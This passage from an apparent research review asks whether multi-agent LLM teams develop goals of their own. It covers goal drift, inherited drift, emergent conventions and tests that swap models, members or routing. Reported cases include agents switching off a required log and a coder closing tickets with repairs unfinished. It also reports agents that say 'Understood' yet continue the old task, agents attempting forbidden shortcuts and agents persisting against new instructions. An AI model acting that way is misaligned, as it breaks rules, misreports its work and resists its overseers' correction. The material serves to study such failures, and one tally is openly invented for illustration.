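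Neither Shen and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues made this swap. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams behaved like single agents again when one member had authority over safety and all members had a written safety document. This result fits an explanation based on lost information and unclaimed responsibility better than one based on a goal that the team would defend.

If a drift persisted, the experimenter could run the same tests on a single agent, given the same narrow tickets one after another, to check whether the model itself tends to drift. If that agent drifted too, the drift would not be specific to the team.

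A team can also seem determined to have its way because several members have said the same thing. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, traced prohibited decisions to the messages behind them by deleting messages and asking the agent to decide again. In a simulated software release, some agents switched off a log that the rules required them to keep. Of the 485 such violations that could be analysed, 61% rested on redundant messages, any one of which would have been enough, and deleting the most important message still left 93% of these violations in place. Only 5% of the 485 rested on messages that worked only in combination, the nearest thing here to synergy.

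## Changing or removing the orchestration to see whose goal remains

To show that a goal belongs to the team, an experimenter has to remove everything else that could be supplying it. The strongest evidence would be a team that kept pursuing a goal after its designers stopped asking for it and rewarding it, found new means when the old ones failed, and kept the goal when someone replaced any single member or piece of code. If a lone agent with the same model and information also pursued the goal, the goal would be the model's. The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed can show whether a team acts as one agent, but finding out whose goal the team acts on requires changes like these.

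A goal could fail these tests and still be the team's own, just as an employee can drop a project on her manager's orders even though finishing it was her own goal.

### Five ways to interfere with the patch team

The best candidate for a goal of the patch team's own is its priority of closing tickets over finishing repairs. Suppose that a coder has recorded this on the ticket board, in a note that tells members to close the original ticket and move anything awkward to a follow-up. As far as anyone knows, no engineer asked for the note. The engineers now want to find out what keeps the priority going, and they can interfere in five ways:

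1. **Change the stated task.** They tell every member that a ticket counts as closed only when the whole repair works, score the team accordingly, and delete the note.
2. **Replace the lead model or the routing code.** A different model writes the tickets, or different code decides who sees what. The other prompts and the score stay the same.
3. **Replace the members one by one.** Each week an agent running on a different model takes over one place, until none of the original members is left.
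4. **Withdraw the routing but leave the shared memory.** The members keep the board and their tools, but no code assigns reviewers, holds back tickets or releases patches.
5. **Give an instruction that conflicts with the record.** They ask for complete repairs but leave the note on the board.

The table gives the result that each position would lead one to expect. "The priority" is always closing tickets first.

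| Change | The team is an instrument | Only the members are agents | The team is a group agent | Agency comes by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stated task | The priority goes once the members know of the change | Each member changes or doesn't, so the team may split | The team settles on one priority, old or new, and organises its work around it | The priority lasts only if the team has come to set its own standard of success |
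| New lead model or routing code | The priority stays, because the score is the same | It goes if the lead model held it, and stays if the coders did | It stays if the team still reaches decisions in the same way | It stays if the members can divide the work themselves |
| New members, one by one | The priority stays, because the score is the same | It fades as the old members leave | It stays, as a company's aims do when staff change | It stays if newcomers learn it from colleagues or the board |
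| No routing, same memory | Work loses direction, except where the board still holds the designers' instructions | Members do what each would do alone | The team may stop being an agent, since its procedures have gone | The priority stays if the members take over the routing |
| New instruction against the record | The team follows the instruction | Members split, depending on their training and what each has read | The team resolves the conflict as a whole and then keeps to the result | The old priority holds only if members maintain the note |

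The instrument view and the group-agent view lead to the same prediction when engineers replace parts of the team without changing what the designers ask for. Replacing parts therefore mainly tests the members-only view, and only a change in what the designers ask for can test the instrument view. The group-agent view leads to a rather loose prediction about a new task, because a group agent, like a person, can change its mind. But the team should still respond as a unit, so a lasting split between members would be evidence against that view.

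Some results would be hard to interpret. The priority might survive a complete change of members because the new members' models, though different, have also learned to call work finished too early. The engineers could check by running each new model alone on the same repair. If the team fails without its routing code, that might show only that its members coordinate badly. A company would also get less done if its telephones and email stopped working, but that wouldn't mean it had never had goals.

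An old goal that survives in shared memory is the hardest result to interpret, because it may be only a stored copy of the designers' instruction. For example, an early system prompt may have told the coders to close tickets promptly, and one of them may have copied this onto the board in its own words. The team would then be following its engineers' old instruction even though they now want something else.

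The engineers could look through old prompts for the origin of the note. They could also rewrite the note to say the opposite without telling anyone. If the coders followed the new wording, the text was sustaining the priority. If they noticed the change, objected and restored the old wording, something else was sustaining it. In Doulcier and colleagues' biological model, a trait outlasted its scaffold only if it concerned how cells responded to each other, which suggests looking for this kind of mutual correction.

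### An invented case: a new lead model

The numbers in this example are invented. The engineers give the patch team the same awkward repair 20 times, resetting the code and the board before each run. They count a run as showing the old priority if the team closes the original ticket while part of the repair is unfinished. This happens in 18 of the 20 runs. They then replace only the lead model and do another 20 runs.

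Suppose the count falls from 18 to 3. If the change had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance only about three times in a million, so the lead model clearly matters. A defender of the members-only view would say that the lead model had the priority and the coders only carried out its tickets. Before accepting this, the engineers would have to look at the other 17 runs. If the team finished the whole repair in most of them, its priority changed. If it never closed a ticket because the new lead model wrote confusing instructions, the engineers have learned only that a badly led team gets little done.

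Now suppose the count falls only to 16. A difference of two or more runs would occur by chance about two times in three, so there is no good evidence that the lead model matters. With only 20 runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The result suggests that the priority does not depend on the lead model alone, but it could still come from the coders' model, the prompts, the score or the board. The engineers would have to go on changing things:

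| Invented runs, 20 of each | Runs with the old priority | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 18 | |
| New lead model | 16 | The priority does not depend on the lead model |
| New lead model, prompts and score | 15 | It does not depend on what the designers now want |
| The same, with the board cleared | 4 | Something on the board sustains it |
| Single agent with the old board and the new prompts and score | 14 | Any agent that reads the board adopts it |
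| The same, with a different result | 3 | It takes a team to sustain it |

A count of 14 in the single-agent runs would make the priority look like an ordinary instruction stored in the memory. A count of 3 would be the most interesting result in the table, because neither the designers' current wishes, nor the model, nor the text on the board would explain the priority alone. The engineers would still need to block the team's usual method to see whether the team found another.

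### Giving a working agent a new goal

Most studies that change an agent's goal partway through a task have tested single agents. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, in an agent that manages shares for a fictional firm. In one version, its prompt sets the goal of reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, but tells it to maximise profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size. The agent has to notice when that happens and switch. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random seeds and scored drift from 0 to 1.

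Of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell the shares they had bought for profit than by buying more of them. So an old goal can seem to persist partly because its results remain, like the patch team's half-finished tickets.

Arike and colleagues also replaced the agents' earlier replies with random sentences. Agents with more of these sentences in their record were worse at returning to their assigned goal, which suggests that they were imitating the record. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

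*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models in the same simulation and tested conditions similar to three of the five interventions.

- **A new task.** A model worked for profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. The researchers could not tell whether the models that carried on had missed the edit or chosen to ignore it.
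- **A new agent with an old record.** GPT-4o mini drifted for 30 steps, and then another model took over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, although both had resisted it when they worked from the start. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.
- **Conflicting instructions.** The system prompt asked for profit and the next message asked for lower emissions. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models mostly followed the message. How well a model kept to the system prompt here was a poor guide to whether it drifted in the other tests.

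GPT-4o mini need not have had a goal to pass on, because a long record of similar actions may be enough to make its successor continue them. An agent that inherits drift this way looks just like a team that keeps its goal through a change of staff. Behavior that survives a change of members is therefore weak evidence that a team has a goal, unless someone also changes the record. Inheritance was weaker in a second simulation, where agents put emergency room patients in order and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable part of the drift it inherited. Menon and colleagues studied single agents and supplied both competing goals themselves, and their models are about a year old or older.

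An agent may also keep pursuing an old goal because it tracks changes poorly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an out-of-date fact even though the update is in the text they were given. Better retrieval does not fix this, since they already have the update.

A team can also drift from its assigned task because of one member or because of how its members interact. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a member that checks answers and accepts only those beyond doubt, putting its own role ahead of the team's task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes something closer to a team-level goal, in which members adapt to one another's reading of a task until it no longer matches what the person who set it meant. It adds that current tests measure how readily agents adopt a wrong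 answer but not how firmly they hold to it afterwards. Whether a goal is the team's own depends on how firmly the members hold to it.

### Old work by members who never heard the news

When a team carries on with an old task, some members may not know that the task has changed. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that records when each member receives the news. In the paper's opening example, two agents are repairing a water network when an authorised notice tells them to deliver bottled water instead. One agent replies "Understood" but goes on repairing. The other goes on repairing because it has lost its connection and hasn't received the notice.

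The researchers constructed three records that have the same summary. In each, the team fails, completes none of the required tasks, and has one member that acknowledged the notice. But in one an informed member does the old work, in another an uninformed member does it, and in the third a member attempts a forbidden shortcut. An engineer who saw only the summaries could not tell a team that resisted its new task from one that never heard of it.

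The length of the test also affects the result. A scripted team that followed a fixed procedure completed 24 of 36 test cases within 18 steps and 34 of 36 within 36 steps. An engineer who stopped watching at step 18 might wrongly conclude that a slow team was resisting the change.

Kim, Agichtein and colleagues also tried a small language model in teams of three. The teams failed all three runs in which the task changed, and no member adopted the new task. But only a third of the members had received notice of the change, and the same model also failed all three runs in which nothing changed. The simulation measures the right things for the patch team, but these runs provide no evidence about the goals of capable models.

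### New members under rules the old ones wrote

In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team's ways of working outlast its members. In their system, members who repeatedly face the same problem can propose a rule. If the rule passes a validation check and wins approval, the software builds it into the code that selects actions and checks shared work. One team kept breaking its own program when members changed interfaces, the points where the program's parts connect. At step 12, a member proposed requiring a review and up-to-date tests for such changes. The team adopted the rule at step 21, first enforced it at step 26, amended it twice, and was still using it at step 336.

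The researchers then gave frozen sets of rules to new members, who worked on a different product and had no access to the old members' memories.

| What the new members received | Share of behavioural tests passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same rules as text and built into the code | 41.2% |

Building the rules into the code gave an advantage of 6.5 percentage points, but the size of that advantage is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6). Du and colleagues call what the rules preserve "organizational capability". The term fits the measurements, which show that the rules helped new members do good work.

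This is a fairly clear case of endogenization. The members wrote part of the orchestration, whereas in the patch team only the engineers write it, and that part later governed agents that had never had contact with the ones that wrote it. This also makes it harder to separate the team from its orchestration, because other agents wrote the code that constrained the new members.

But the researchers set the tests, so the members had improved how the team pursued its goal without changing the goal. The new members also could not show any attachment to the rules, because the researchers had switched off their power to revise them. A more informative experiment would change what the tests reward and let the members vote on the rules. If they kept a rule that now lowered their score, and defended it against proposals to retire it, the rule would look more like a standard of their own.

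### Teams with and without a coordinator

Several experiments compare the same models with and without an agent in charge, which is close to replacing or removing the patch team's lead model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 260 combinations of model, type of task and arrangement, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each arrangement. The table shows how two kinds of team differed from a single agent in their average results on four of the six types of task.

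| Task | Lead model in charge | Members debate as equals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the video game Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether a team had a lead model. A single agent could make an item in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. When a lead model split the same job among three team members, two of them did unnecessary work. But lead models helped to catch mistakes. The researchers estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without contact, and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead model.

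Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams did worse when members chose their own tasks, but a little outside structure may be enough to prevent this. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) fixed the order in which agents worked but let them choose their roles, across 25,000 tasks and groups of 4 to 256 agents. These teams did 14% better than centrally coordinated ones and 44% better than fully autonomous ones. Eight agents invented 5,006 different roles. Weaker models did better with rigid structure, so how much orchestration a team can do without depends on its members.

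Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, came closest to separating the effect of routing from that of memory. They ran the same five specialist agents under 15 settings, from full control by a manager to full freedom to pass work around. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator split each problem and sent some pieces to the managed arrangement and others to the free one. They recorded each agent's share of the work and compared these shares on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

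Changing the routing or the size of the pieces moved the shares by less than 0.2. Memory was associated with a much larger difference. On a set of exam-style questions, the shares under the two arrangements differed by 0.583 when the agents' memory came from a different collection of problems, and by 0.015 when it came from questions of the same kind. If this holds for other teams, an engineer who rewrites the patch team's routing but not its memory may change little.

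Each experiment gave every arrangement the same task and measured how well the teams did it or who did the work. To learn whose goal the teams were pursuing, the researchers would have had to change the task for some teams and compare how quickly those with and without a coordinator switched to the new one.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Another kind of experiment has no group task to remove. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see only their own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population or a common aim.

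The populations still settled on a single letter. With three of the four models this took about 15 rounds, and populations of up to 200 agents did the same. The letters were all equally good, but some won much more often than others, and this was not always because individual agents preferred them. Given only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but populations of these agents tended to settle on M.

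The imbalance comes from how agents react to what has happened to them. An agent that had failed to match twice, choosing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulate as agents meet. A defender of the members-only view can point out that the asymmetry is in each agent's dispositions, and a defender of the group-agent view can reply that it has no effect until the agents interact.

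Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, which resembles replacing members one by one with newcomers with a different goal. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In populations running on Llama 3.1 70B, agents that had settled on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any newcomers.

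Nobody set these conventions, and some withstood a good deal of pressure, which the other experiments don't show for anything a group arrived at by itself. But a convention is not yet a goal. People in Britain drive on the left because everyone else does, not because the country has that as a goal. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, and matching letters was the way to do it. They also set the points and kept them in place throughout. A population that went on defending its letter after the points were removed would be a much better candidate for a group with its own goal.
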